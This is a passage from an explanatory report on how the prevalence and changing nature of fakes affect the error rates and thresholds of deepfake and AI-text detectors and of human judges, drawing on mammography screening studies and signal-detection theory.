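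Correcting for prevalence is not enough. In one worked example, a doctor wants to test patients of whom 10% have a bacterial infection. One study compared hospital patients who had the infection with patients from an orthopaedic clinic, and reported a 97% hit rate and a 3% false-alarm rate. At the correct prevalence of 10%, a positive result would then be right 78% of the time. A second study tested the general population and found rates of 72% and 8%, which make a positive result right only half the time at the same prevalence.

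Usher-Smith and colleagues also cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which found a significant association between prevalence and at least one of the two rates. The false-alarm rate rose by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each extra point of prevalence, while the hit rate showed no consistent trend. Across 6,909 studies in Cochrane's reviews of medical tests, however, both rates rose with prevalence. The odds of catching an ill person were 47% higher in the quarter of studies with the highest prevalence than in the quarter with the lowest, and the odds of correctly clearing a healthy person were 53% lower.

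A change of that size would take the detector with 80% hits and 1% false alarms to about 85% and 2%, and cut the likelihood ratio of its flags from 80 to about 40. Its d′ would hardly change, so someone who saw only the published rates would think the threshold had been lowered.

Prevalence itself probably doesn't change the error rates, because the hit rate counts only ill people and the false-alarm rate only healthy ones. More likely, something else changes along with prevalence. Hospital patients tend to have more advanced disease, which is easier to detect, and healthy people referred to a specialist often have other conditions that resemble the disease. Doctors who expect to find a disease may also see it more readily. Errors in the final diagnosis, against which researchers judge the test, also distort the measured rates, by amounts that depend on prevalence. The false-alarm rate moved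 more consistently than the hit rate in the 23 meta-analyses, so the healthy people probably differ more from one setting to another than the ill do.

How far this applies to fakes depends partly on whether being fake is a matter of degree. A video is usually either a camera recording or the output of a generator, so few videos are borderline. But an essay can contain any amount of chatbot prose, much as blood can contain any amount of glucose, and a small change in how people write can move many essays across the line between real and fake.

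### New thresholds for breast-screening software

Detectors can also fail when prevalence hasn't changed. *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* describes a test of Mia, a commercial program, on 55,916 past mammograms from a Scottish screening service. At the vendor's preset threshold, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women for further tests, whereas the service had recalled 5.0%. The vendor then set a new threshold with local data, but the recall rate still jumped for each X-ray unit when that unit's own software was upgraded. Mia's monthly recall rate would have been between 8% and 13% before the upgrade and between 24% and 39% after it. The human first readers of the same images recalled about as many women as before.

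Mia ranked the images well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.95, so the threshold caused most of the errors. The vendor set a threshold of 0.27 for images from before the upgrade and 0.43 for later images. With these, Mia would have recalled 13.0% of women and caught 91.4% of the cancers that screening had found. Setting these thresholds took more than 200 mammograms with confirmed cancers, which a small clinic would struggle to collect.

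Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, had a similar experience when they ran Google's system alongside the usual readers at 12 London sites in 2023. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.98, the same as on older mammograms. But they had chosen the threshold with data from 2016, and the system recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first readers. After about two weeks they made the threshold stricter, and the system's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%. They relied mainly on the recall rate because cancers, only 73 in the trial's 9,266 screenings, were too rare to show quickly whether the hit rate had changed.

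Changing the threshold is sometimes not enough to fix a detector's performance. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran one program on images from three makes of X-ray machine in a Swiss screening programme. Giving each make its own threshold cut the share of mammograms flagged from 18.6% to 12.7%, and the program caught slightly more cancers overall. On the Philips machines, however, it caught 23 of 35 cancers with the shared threshold and only 27 with a separate one, while pairs of radiologists had caught 33. The numbers are small, but the researchers suggest withdrawing AI from some machines.

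### More fakes usually means different fakes

The share of fakes often rises because a new generator has made them cheaper or more convincing, and a detector trained on older fakes may not recognise the new ones. Genuine material also changes as platforms shrink and recompress uploads, and as phones and editing programs use AI to sharpen photographs or remove noise from recordings.

*Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measured some of these differences in 232 images and 173 videos that had circulated on social media in connection with political events. Most of the images were 720p or 480p. Both the real and the fake images had frequency patterns (a measure of fine detail) unlike those in laboratory collections. The best detectors from universities and government had an area under the ROC curve of about 0.75 for images and 0.74 for videos. Commercial detectors generally did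 better, but they too had difficulty with the videos.

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues, 2025), the best-known test of this kind, contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images from 88 websites, in 52 languages. Most are items that people found suspicious in 2024 and either sent to TrueMedia.org, a free detection service, or flagged on the social network X. Seven people labelled the items by tracing original sources, reading fact-checks and looking for signs of AI, and excluded any they couldn't settle.

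They ran nine open-source detectors on this material and on the test sets from each detector's original publication. The table gives the area under the ROC curve for the best detector in each medium on the new material, and for the best commercial detector as of December 2024.

| Medium | Open-source, original tests | Open-source, 2024 material | Open-source, retrained on part of the 2024 material | Best commercial |
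|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.90 |

The paper reports that the area under the ROC curve fell by an average of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, though its own table gives about 41% for video. A 50% fall is about the worst possible, because it takes a near-perfect detector down to guessing.

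People mostly submitted items to TrueMedia.org that they weren't sure about, so both the real items and the fakes are probably harder than average, and a platform that scans every upload might see lower error rates. This is the spectrum effect again, with TrueMedia.org in the hospital's position. For audio, the labelling has the opposite effect on commercial detectors, making their error rates look lower. When sources couldn't settle whether a clip was fake, the team called it fake only if it sounded wrong and at least two commercial detectors agreed.

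Detectors were 31% less accurate on videos in which some faces were fake and others real. Retraining on the new material roughly halved that gap, but the gap for videos with non-face edits, such as a changed object or background, grew from 17% to 35%. Background music raised the miss rate of the retrained audio detectors by 26%.

Results since then are mixed. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) tuned the training of one of the weak image detectors more carefully and reached 81% accuracy on the 2024 images. That was 18 points higher than before and about level with the best commercial product, so some of the original failure was due to poor retraining. But detectors also fail on newer material. Miyachi and Uys describe a benchmark in which simple reductions in quality defeated most open-source detectors, and *VendorBench-100*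 (2026) calls the evidence from real-world material "consistently discouraging".

The most recent video test is *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026). It matched 271 real clips with 2,420 five-second fakes of people speaking to a camera or an interviewer, made with seven generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. Nine academic detectors trained on a 2019 face-manipulation dataset had areas under the ROC curve of 0.76 to 0.94 on a 2025 collection of face-swaps and talking faces, but 0.44 to 0.70 on the new clips. The two detectors that analyse motion over time did much worse on the commercial generators than on the open-source ones. One of them had an area of 0.35 on the commercial clips, so it tended to rate the fakes as more genuine than the real videos. The test included no commercial detector, so its results reflect the effect of old training data more than the best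 performance a platform could buy.

People also caught fewer of the fakes among the new clips, 52.6% compared with 74.5% in the 2025 collection, while their accuracy on real videos was similar. They called only 24% of the real clips fake, so they were about twice as likely to answer "fake" for a fake as for a real clip. These rates correspond to a d′ of about 0.8, which is weak but better than guessing, although Shykula and colleagues describe 52.6% as near chance.

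These benchmarks compare old material with new rather than varying only the prevalence of fakes in the same material, so they can't show that prevalence alone changes a detector's error rates. They do show that the rates change over time, and prevalence has been rising over the same period.

### New language models and 23 detectors

The clearest evidence on text comes from Nakajima and Mizuno, who held the human writing fixed and changed only the AI model. They had 23 language models rewrite each of 4,000 scientific abstracts published before ChatGPT. The models came from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba and were released between June 2023 and August 2026. Nakajima and Mizuno trained detectors on the rewrites and set each threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of human abstracts.

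Detectors trained on the model they were judging caught a median of 99.9% of its rewrites. Institutions usually have to judge a new model with a detector trained on earlier ones. This worked well for 18 of the 20 models that had a predecessor from the same company, with a median hit rate of 95.4%. But the hit rate was only 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer, which Meta released in August 2026. Just before that release, detectors trained on Meta's earlier models had caught more than 99% of the next model's rewrites. The detectors failed suddenly at particular releases, with no gradual decline to warn their operators. Detectors trained only on new models can also fail. Those trained on OpenAI's three latest models caught at most 0.2% of the rewrites by GPT-4.

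An institution might respond by running all 23 detectors and acting if any of them flags a text. This catches nearly everything, including 98.6% of the Muse-Glimmer rewrites, but it also flags 11.9% of human abstracts. That figure would have been 21% if the detectors' errors had been independent. It was lower because several detectors wrongly flagged some of the same human abstracts. The combined false-alarm rate rose with almost every detector added, although each detector's own rate stayed within its 1% ceiling.

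The ceiling therefore has to apply to the whole system. Nakajima and Mizuno set the 23 detectors' thresholds so that together they flagged about 1% of human abstracts. For the median model, the detectors together still caught 99.3% of rewrites, but they missed one in six of Muse-Glimmer's. A single detector trained on rewrites from all 23 models, including Muse-Glimmer, flagged 0.8% of human abstracts and missed one in three Muse-Glimmer rewrites.

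The commercial detector Pangram wrongly flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts, but its miss rate also varied widely with the model that did the rewriting. It passed 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites as human and 79.8% of Muse-Glimmer's. If a fifth of submissions were rewrites by GPT-5, about 2% of the papers Pangram passed as human would be AI-written, compared with about 17% if the rewrites were by Muse-Glimmer. The miss rate didn't follow the models' release dates. GPT-5 was among the easiest models for Pangram to catch, although the performance of the researchers' own detectors had dropped sharply on its rewrites. Pangram's miss rate also varied by field, from 26.5% in the social sciences to 45.2% in the health sciences.

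A limit on false accusations still holds when a new language model appears, because the model doesn't change what people wrote before it existed. The cost rule is more vulnerable because it also depends on the hit rate. When a detector trained on the company's older models is used on text from Meta's new model, the likelihood ratio of a flag falls from about 99 to about 4. If a fifth of the abstracts are AI rewrites, the chance that a flag is right falls from 96% to 49%.

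### Edited text and disputed definitions

Human writing is also changing, partly because of the same language models. Karr and colleagues ran Pangram on 306 published abstracts from 2013 to 2015 and 336 from 2023 to 2025. It flagged none of the older abstracts as AI-written and 14.9% of the newer ones. Some of the newer authors had probably used AI, but nobody knows which, so at most 14.9% of the newer abstracts were false alarms.

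Most of those flags are probably correct. Human prose would have had to change a great deal in ten years to raise the false-alarm rate from below 1% to 15%, and Nakajima and Mizuno cite an estimate that language models had modified at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts published in 2024. But the rate varies widely by field. Pangram flagged 2.1% of recent abstracts in chemistry and 26.6% in theology. Theologians may use AI more, or the detector may react to a style common in their field. It also flagged 92% of AI-edited abstracts in theology and 74% in chemistry, which suggests that at least part of the difference comes from the detector.

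Karr and colleagues also had an AI model revise each abstract. Pangram flagged 80.1% of the revised recent abstracts and 64.4% of the revised older ones. The researchers treat these revisions as light editing of the kind many institutions allow, but they asked the model to rewrite the text to improve the prose and to make at least some changes. Pangram might flag fewer abstracts if the model corrected only the grammar.

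Changing the threshold made little difference.

| Pangram threshold | Recent originals flagged | Revised recent abstracts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 15.8% | 85.1% |
| 0.5 | 14.9% | 80.1% |
| 0.6 | 14.9% | 79.8% |

Few abstracts score in the middle of the scale, so moving the threshold within that range reclassifies hardly any of them. GPTZero showed the same pattern at lower rates, flagging about 9% of the originals and 48% of the revisions at both higher thresholds.

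The 80% are hits if the institution bans all AI help and false alarms if it allows AI editing. In the second case, the false-alarm rate depends on how many honest authors use AI editing. If 10% of them do and the detector flags 80% of edited texts, at least 8% of honest authors will be flagged, even if the detector never errs on unedited writing. If half of them do, at least 40% will be. Wholesale AI writing and permitted editing are likely to spread together, so the false-alarm rate would rise with the prevalence of fakes, as it does in medicine.

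Similar disputes arise over images and video. Chandra and colleagues count a dubbed video as real if only the sound has changed, but as fake if AI has altered the speaker's lips to match. Lin and colleagues point out that crude edits made without AI can mislead voters just as well, and that platforms that label only AI-made content may falsely reassure people about the rest.

### Failures that a new threshold can repair

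If a detector's scores shift up or down but it still ranks fakes above real items, a new threshold restores most of its performance. This happened with Mia in Scotland and Google's system in London. Shifted scores were also most of the problem with the speech detector that Zhou and Wang tested on a new collection, although its ranking had got worse too.

If a detector no longer reliably scores fakes above real items, changing its threshold won't help. A detector that catches 3.8% of fakes at a 1% false-alarm rate has a d′ of about 0.55 if the two-bell-curve model holds. Lowering its threshold until it caught 80% of the fakes would also flag about 61% of human-written abstracts. The video detectors with areas under the ROC curve close to 0.5 have the same problem. They need retraining on the new material, and until then their operators shouldn't treat a "real" verdict as evidence that a video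 is real.

Changing the threshold or retraining the detector won't resolve a dispute over definitions. An institution can't determine its detector's false-alarm rate until it decides whether AI editing counts as cheating.

The area under the ROC curve is a quick way to tell a threshold problem from a ranking problem, but an operator with a strict limit on false positives should also refit the threshold on new real items and measure how many fakes the detector then catches.

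### A routine for re-testing

An operator can find out which of these has happened with three sets of items whose origin is certain. The first is a fixed, dated set of real items, such as essays from before ChatGPT or photographs the operator took. The second is recent real items that have gone through the same phones, platforms and editing tools as the incoming stream. The third is fresh fakes from the generators now in use.

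The fixed set shows whether the detector has changed, which matters because vendors update their products. On 30 September 2026, shortly after Nakajima and Mizuno finished their tests, Pangram retired the version they had used, so their error rates describe a product that customers can no longer use. But the fixed set can't show whether the real material has changed. In Scotland, for example, mammograms from before the upgrade would have kept the same scores after it.

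| What a re-test finds | Likely reason | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| More false alarms on the fixed real set | The detector has changed | Reset the threshold |
| More false alarms on recent real items only | Equipment, compression or editing has changed | Reset the threshold on recent items, and check the hit rate again |
| Fewer hits, but the area under the ROC curve is steady | Scores have slid | Reset the threshold |
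| Fewer hits, and the area has fallen | The detector doesn't recognise a new generator | Retrain or replace the detector |
| Many flags on AI-edited items at every threshold | The rules don't say what counts as fake | Settle the rule first |

Recent real text is the hardest to collect, because nobody can certify that a stranger wrote an essay unaided. Testers can watch people write, as Dycke and colleagues did with 99 volunteers. Recent photographs and recordings are easier to collect, since the tester can make them and upload them to the platform so that they go through its compression.

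The real sets have to be much larger than the set of fakes. Fifty fresh fakes are enough to reveal a collapse like the one at GPT-5, because a detector that should catch 95% of them, or about 47, would catch only about 13. But if the false-alarm rate doubles from 1% to 2%, 100 real items would produce only one extra flag, which could easily be luck. With 1,000 real items there would be ten extra flags, which is fairly clear evidence that the rate has risen.

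Nakajima and Mizuno argue that re-tests should be timed to the release of new models, and that the fakes should include output from older models, since people go on using them. They also found that the two models whose vocabulary differed most from that of their company's earlier models were the two that escaped the older detectors. This difference may serve as an early warning. An operator can check it as soon as a model comes out, with only a sample of its writing, although the researchers haven't yet shown that it predicts future failures. Changes to cameras, phone codecs and platform compression also warrant a re-test, as does each update to the detector.

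Breast screening has a working model for this. *Monitoring AI Software Updates in Mammography* compared two versions of a commercial program, using test sets from a standing quality-assurance scheme for staff who read mammograms in Britain's National Health Service. Cancers make up a far larger share of those sets than of ordinary screening, which may make human readers recall more women than usual.

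Re-tests on known fakes will overstate the hit rate wherever people deliberately disguise theirs.

Between re-tests, the share of incoming items that the detector flags is worth watching but can be misleading. A jump in recalls was a good warning sign in London because the share of women with cancer is fairly stable from month to month, but the share of fakes in a stream can change quickly. Suppose that 10% of the abstracts sent to a journal are AI rewrites and its detector catches 99% of them with a 1% false alarm rate, so that it flags about 11% of submissions. If the share of rewrites rises to 40%, and they all come from a new model whose rewrites the detector catches only 3.8% of the time, the share flagged falls to about 2%. An editor who looked only at that number would conclude that AI rewrites had become rarer.

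## Which way human judges shift when fakes become rarer or more common

Unlike a detector's threshold, a person's can shift without anyone deciding to change it. In some experiments, people report a target less readily as targets become rarer, and in others they do so more readily. With deepfakes, the first shift would make people miss more fakes when fakes are rare, and the second would lead to more false accusations. Most of the evidence concerns weapons, tumours and coloured dots. Only two published experiments seem to have varied the share of deepfakes, and their results point in opposite directions.

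### Missing what is rare

Psychologists call the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search cluttered pictures for a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. In 2007 Wolfe and a larger team had people look for guns and knives in simulated airport X-rays. People again missed considerably more weapons when the share of bags containing one fell from 50% to 2%. The main cause was a higher criterion, according to Lyu and colleagues' account of this work.

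People also stop looking sooner when they rarely find anything, which Wolfe and Michael Van Wert proposed in 2010 is a separate part of the effect. A higher criterion only trades false alarms for misses, whereas stopping early makes people worse at telling fakes from real clips because they use less of the evidence. When Josephs and colleagues cut their face clips from 12 seconds to two, d′ fell from 1.29 to 1.04. A moderator who hasn't seen a fake all week may well stop watching early too, though nobody seems to have measured this.

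Experts also tend to miss more targets when targets are rare. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe tested this in a working clinic (*If you don't find it often, you often don't find it*, 2013). Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening workload, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. Prevalence may not explain the whole difference, since radiologists who know they are taking a test may look harder.

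In an earlier laboratory study, *Prevalence effect in a laboratory environment* (2003), David Gur and colleagues had fourteen readers judge chest images at prevalences from 2% to 28% and found no significant change in the area under their ROC curves. The area would stay the same if only the threshold moved, so this conflicts with the other results less than it seems to. The highest prevalence was also well below the 50% that Wolfe and Evans used for comparison.

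Missing a larger share of targets when they are rare can be reasonable, since the cost rule also raises the threshold as targets become rarer. But a missed cancer or gun is far worse than a needless second look, so radiologists and baggage screeners have less reason to accept the extra misses.

### Finding targets that aren't there

David Levari and colleagues reported the opposite tendency in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018). They showed people dots one at a time, ranging from blue to purple, and asked whether each was blue. At first, half the dots came from the blue half of the range, but this share gradually fell to 6%. As blue dots became rare, people began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. The same thing happened when threatening faces or unethical research proposals became rarer.

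The change still occurred when the researchers warned people about it, and when they told people to be consistent and paid them to do so. When blue dots became more common instead, people's idea of blue narrowed.

If people treat "fake" in the same way, they would become more suspicious of genuine videos as fakes became rarer, and less likely to call any given video fake as fakes became more common. Both shifts are the opposite of what the cost rule recommends. The first would also break a fixed ceiling on false accusations, because it would raise the false-alarm rate.

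### Why feedback changes the direction

Lyu and colleagues, including Wolfe and Levari, suspected that the two effects differed because of feedback. Levari's participants never found out whether their answers were right, whereas the low-prevalence effect usually appears in experiments that give feedback.

They tested this with 51 people and the same kind of coloured dots. Each person judged 600 dots with feedback after every answer and another 600 without. In both runs, half of the first 200 dots came from the blue half of the range, and that share then dropped to 10% without warning.

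With feedback, people answered "blue" less often for every shade once blue dots became rare, which is the low-prevalence effect. Without feedback, they answered "blue" more often, as Levari's participants had. In both cases d′ stayed much the same, while c rose with feedback and fell without it.

The proposed explanation is that people try to behave consistently but keep track of different things. Suppose a judge has a d′ of 2 and keeps the threshold fixed where the curves cross. The table shows what that judge would experience over 100 items.

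| Fakes in 100 items | "Fake" answers | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23 | 2 | 14 |
| 50 | 50 | 8 | 8 |
| 90 | 77 | 14 | 2 |

When fakes fall from 50 to 10 out of 100, a judge who gets feedback sees that nearly all the errors are now false alarms and becomes stricter to avoid them. A judge without feedback sees only that "fake" answers have dropped from 50 to 23, takes this as a sign of having become too strict, and compensates by answering "fake" more often. When fakes rise to 90, both shifts reverse, so the judge with feedback becomes more willing to answer "fake" and the judge without feedback becomes less willing.

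The explanation fits the results, but Lyu and colleagues didn't ask people what they were monitoring, and they think the adjustment is probably unconscious. It also doesn't explain why, with feedback, people at 10% prevalence failed to report even some of the bluest dots, which no reasonable threshold would exclude. They also answered about 30 milliseconds faster, so some of the extra misses may come from haste.

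A second experiment replaced the dots with shapes that ranged from bumpy to rounded, and 48 people judged whether each was rounded. With feedback, the low-prevalence effect appeared again. Without feedback, the opposite effect appeared only in people who did that half of the experiment first. People who had already done the half with feedback kept the strict threshold they had learned.

### Skin lesions, blood cells and rewards

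Later experiments have mostly confirmed the effect of feedback, but the shift without feedback is much less reliable. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, collected more than 300,000 judgements from 803 users of a medical image-labelling app, most of them medical students or people with no medical qualification. They judged whether skin lesions were melanomas or harmless moles in blocks of 80 images, of which either 20% or 50% were melanomas, and received feedback on every image or none at all. With feedback, people were clearly more reluctant to answer "melanoma" in the 20% blocks. Without it, the average c was 0.34 in the 50% blocks and 0.31 in the 20% blocks. This difference is in the same direction as Levari's, but it was too small to rule out chance.

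Wolfe mainly wanted to know whether one block affects the next. People were stricter after a block with feedback and few melanomas, whatever the prevalence in the new block, and more lenient after a block with feedback and many melanomas. Blocks without feedback had no clear effect on the next one. The carried-over threshold lasted through the whole second block, and the delay between blocks made no significant difference, even though some pairs of blocks fell on different days.

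Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) found a similar result with blood cells in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, which had 26 novices and 24 medical professionals identify cancerous cells. With feedback, both groups became more reluctant to call a cell cancerous when cancerous cells were rare, though the professionals shifted less. Without feedback, prevalence made little difference to either group. The professionals were reluctant from the start, possibly because cancerous cells are rare in their work. Lyu and colleagues also cite a study in which fingerprint examiners showed the low-prevalence effect with feedback and no shift without it.

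In a conference abstract, *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox (2026) extended the test to visual search. People looked for a letter T among Ls, and either 80% or 20% of the displays contained a T. The 106 people who got feedback missed Ts more often at 20% and gave up sooner on displays without one. Another 98 people, who got no feedback, made more false alarms at 20%, and their miss rate didn't reliably change.

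Reward schemes hardly changed people's decisions in *The joint effect of feedback order and reward schemes* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), although they might be expected to pull the threshold back, since the cost rule depends on the harm of each error. In one experiment, correct answers on rare and ordinary targets had the same expected value, and in another, a miss carried a severe penalty. The order of feedback mattered more. People who began without feedback answered "target" more readily than people who began with feedback and then lost it.

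These studies consistently find that people who get feedback miss more targets when targets are rare (the low-prevalence effect). When targets become rarer and there is no feedback, people become more willing to call things targets in some tasks (dots, shapes, letter search) and change little or not at all in others (lesions, blood cells, fingerprints). One reason may be that "blue" in the dot task has no correct boundary, so people without feedback can redraw it, while whether a lesion is a melanoma doesn't depend on the viewer's judgment. If so, concept change should affect judgments of essays more than judgments of videos, since the line between real and fake is harder to draw for an essay.

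### Two experiments with deepfakes

The two experiments on deepfakes both appeared in 2024 and differ in whether participants got feedback. Josephs and colleagues told people after every clip whether they had been right. One group of about 180 people saw 100 of the silent face clips from 2019, half of them fake. For another group of the same size, 20% of the clips were fake.

When fakes were rarer, people caught fewer of them, which is known as the low-prevalence effect. The hit rate fell from 73.3% to 54.8%, and the false-alarm rate fell from 28% to 16%. The criterion rose from −0.01 to 0.48, while d′ fell from 1.29 to 1.19, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

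(The size of this shift is easy to get wrong. The published article gives an effect size of 1.66 for the change in criterion when fakes were rare and 0.48 when people saw only two seconds of each clip. The text of the 2023 preprint, *Artifact magnification on deepfake videos increases human detection and subjective confidence*, has these the other way round. The published figures are the ones that fit the criteria themselves, which were 0.48 and 0.11.)

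For *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues had 1,006 people each judge 20 speeches by Donald Trump and Joe Biden. The speeches came as transcripts, subtitled silent video, audio or video with sound, and the fakes used lip-syncing and cloned voices made with 2023 tools. Some people got four fakes and others got 16. Participants learned the share of fakes, and which of their answers were right, only at the end.

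The people who saw 16 fakes were 7.2 percentage points more accurate on real speeches and 5.8 points less accurate on fakes than the people who saw only four, so they answered "fake" less readily. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, and the abstract reports no significant effect of prevalence on people's ability to tell real from fake.

| | Josephs and colleagues | Groh and colleagues |
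|---|---|---|
| Share of fakes | 50% or 20% | 20% or 80% |
| Feedback | after every clip | none until the end |
| Judgements per person | 100 | 20 |
| Material | silent clips of unknown people | speeches by two presidents |
| When fakes were rarer | less ready to answer "fake" | more ready to answer "fake" |

This matches the pattern that Lyu and colleagues found with dots. People who had feedback became stricter when fakes were rare, and people without feedback became more lenient. But the match is inferred from two studies that differ in much besides feedback. Viewers of a presidential speech can consider whether the president would say such a thing, which viewers of a silent clip of a stranger can't do. The studies also used different ranges of prevalence, and 20 speeches give people little time to notice a pattern in their own answers.

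The explanation may differ too. In the dot experiments, people saw the targets become rarer, but each of Groh's participants saw a single mix throughout. Someone who called 13 of 20 speeches fake could compare that only with their own expectation of how many fakes there ought to be. In a preprint of the study, Groh and colleagues suggest that people don't expect a very high share of fakes and therefore hold back from answering "fake" when the share is that high. This is close to the idea that people without feedback watch their own answers, but the standard comes from ordinary life instead of from the start of the experiment.

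An experiment could settle this by showing participants the same clips while varying the share of fakes, and giving feedback to only some participants. Nobody seems to have run one with deepfakes, and no experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied the share of fakes. Both results therefore come from fakes much cruder than today's. Better fakes would lower d′ and so increase the shift that the cost rule requires.

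### How far people move

Participants in the study by Josephs and colleagues shifted their threshold in the direction that reduces errors, but not far enough to minimize them. With a fifth of the clips fake and both errors equally bad, the best c is 1.07 at a d′ of 1.29, or 1.16 at the slightly lower d′ that people had in that condition. Their c was 0.48. That threshold would be best for someone who thinks the errors are equally bad and believes about 36% of the clips are fake, or for someone who knows the share is 20% and thinks a miss is a little over twice as bad as a false alarm.

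Part of the shortfall may come from averaging c over all 100 clips, including the early ones, when people were still learning how rare fakes were. People may also have been reluctant to let most fakes pass, which the best threshold requires.

At these rates, people judging 1,000 clips with 200 fakes would miss 90 fakes and wrongly flag 128 real clips, for 218 errors. They would have made about 280 errors with the hit and false-alarm rates of the group that saw equal numbers of real and fake clips, and about 175 if they had shifted all the way to the best threshold for their skill. The feedback therefore improved their decisions, but by this measure they still did worse than someone who called every clip real without watching, who would make 200 errors.

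Majority votes hid the problem. When Josephs and colleagues took the most common answer for each clip, it was right 84% of the time when half the clips were fake and 82% when a fifth were. They describe such group answers as more resilient than individual ones, but always answering "real" would have scored 80% if a fifth of the clips in that comparison were fake.

The shift matters much less when fakes are easy to spot. Other participants saw fakes whose flaws a computer model had exaggerated, so that the faces rippled and warped. Their d′ was about 3.8, and their hit rate was 95.1% when half the clips were fake and 94.9% when a fifth were. Their criterion rose only from 0.13 to 0.22. The drop of nearly 19 percentage points in the hit rate for ordinary fakes therefore came from a moderate change of threshold in people who were already poor at spotting them.

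Groh's participants shifted their thresholds in the opposite direction from the one that would reduce errors. The 7.2- and 5.8-point differences correspond to a rise in c of roughly 0.2 as fakes went from 20% to 80%, if accuracy was near the 58% to 74% that people averaged on the different formats. The c that minimizes errors would have fallen by about 2.2 even for video with sound, where people did best. Each group would have made fewer errors with the other group's threshold. In 1,000 speeches, 800 of them fake, the more lenient threshold of the people who saw few fakes would have prevented about 46 misses and added about 14 false alarms. With 200 fakes, the stricter threshold of the people who saw many fakes would have prevented about 58 false alarms and added about 12 misses.

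These shifts are small. Someone who cares only about limiting false accusations against honest speakers would prefer how Groh's participants behaved when fakes were common, because they suspected fewer real speeches. Honest speakers fare worse when fakes are rare, as they are on most platforms and in most newsrooms.

### What kind of feedback people get at work

Few people who judge fakes for a living work under either laboratory condition, because the feedback they get is one-sided. Wolfe describes the same problem at airports, where a screener who stops a bag soon learns whether it held a weapon but probably gets no feedback after missing one. A student wrongly accused of using a chatbot will protest, and a photographer whose genuine picture is taken down will appeal, but a teacher who accepts an AI essay as human usually gets no sign of the mistake.

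If people adjust to the errors they can see, one-sided feedback of this kind should make them more reluctant to call something fake at any prevalence, since false alarms are the only errors they learn about. This would protect honest people when fakes are rare but let more fakes through as they become common. This is a guess, however, and Lyu and colleagues say that nobody knows how incomplete or delayed feedback affects the threshold.

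Moderators who switch tasks may also keep their old threshold for a while. Wolfe's results suggest that after a period of judging rare targets with feedback, people need more evidence to report a target in whatever they judge next, at least for a short time. Someone who moves from a general upload queue to a queue of reported videos, where fakes are far more common, might therefore miss more of them at first.

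### Do people now lean towards "fake"?

Changes in prevalence shift judges from an initial bias, which may have changed as deepfakes became well known. Older studies of video found a clear lean towards "real". In *Fooled twice* (Köbis, Doležalová and Soraperra, 2021), 210 people watched 16 short clips after being told that each had a 50% chance of being a deepfake. They still answered "authentic" 67.4% of the time, and 14 of them said it about every clip. Their response bias (c) was 0.52 and their sensitivity (d′) only 0.48. Neither a warning about the dangers of deepfakes nor payment for accuracy changed this. Participants may have leaned towards "authentic" because they kept using the rate they were used to outside the experiment, where nearly all videos are real.

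The clips came from the same family of face videos that Josephs and colleagues used. Participants in the Josephs study had feedback and saw equal numbers of real and fake clips, and their c was almost exactly zero. That fits the idea that feedback removes an initial bias, although the two studies chose their clips differently.

A 2025 study of images seems to show the reverse. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, Li, Wang and colleagues asked 192 people which answer they lean towards when they can't decide. Of those who had judged everyday scenes, 70% said "AI-generated", compared with 89% of those who had judged scenes of war, disasters, politics and similar subjects. Li and colleagues call this a crisis of trust.

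Half the images were fake, but by the paper's accuracy figures the everyday group answered "AI" for only about 39% of the images and the other group for about 30%. People were at least somewhat certain of their answers for about 52% of the original images and about 23% of those that had been printed, scanned or photographed from a screen. If most of them really chose "AI" whenever they were in doubt, as they said, they should have given that answer much more often. Either they counted only a few hard cases as "can't decide", or they don't have the habit they described. They were asked about it after the test, when many of them may have been thinking about how often AI images fool people.

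The table compares how readily people answered "fake" in several studies. Most values of c are rough estimates from average rates, and a positive value means people leaned towards "real".

| Study | Material | Fakes called fake | Real items called fake | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Köbis and colleagues, 2021 | short clips of faces | 40% | 25% | +0.5 |
| Josephs and colleagues, 2024, with feedback | silent clips of faces | 73% | 28% | 0.0 |
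| Li and colleagues, 2025 | images of everyday scenes | 58% | 20% | +0.3 |
| Li and colleagues, 2025 | images of war, disasters and the like | 40% | 21% | +0.5 |
| Tan and colleagues, 2026 | photographs from disputes | 65% | 36% | 0.0 |
| Shykula and colleagues, 2026 | clips of people speaking | 53% | 24% | +0.3 |

None of these groups leaned clearly towards "fake", and the two most recent video and image studies don't look very different from the one in 2021. Participants in another study, *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), called 63% of images fake at first, but this bias shrank after a few images. Over the whole study they were right about 76% of AI images and 74% of photographs, which implies a c of about zero. Telling people what a test is about may make them more suspicious for the first few items.

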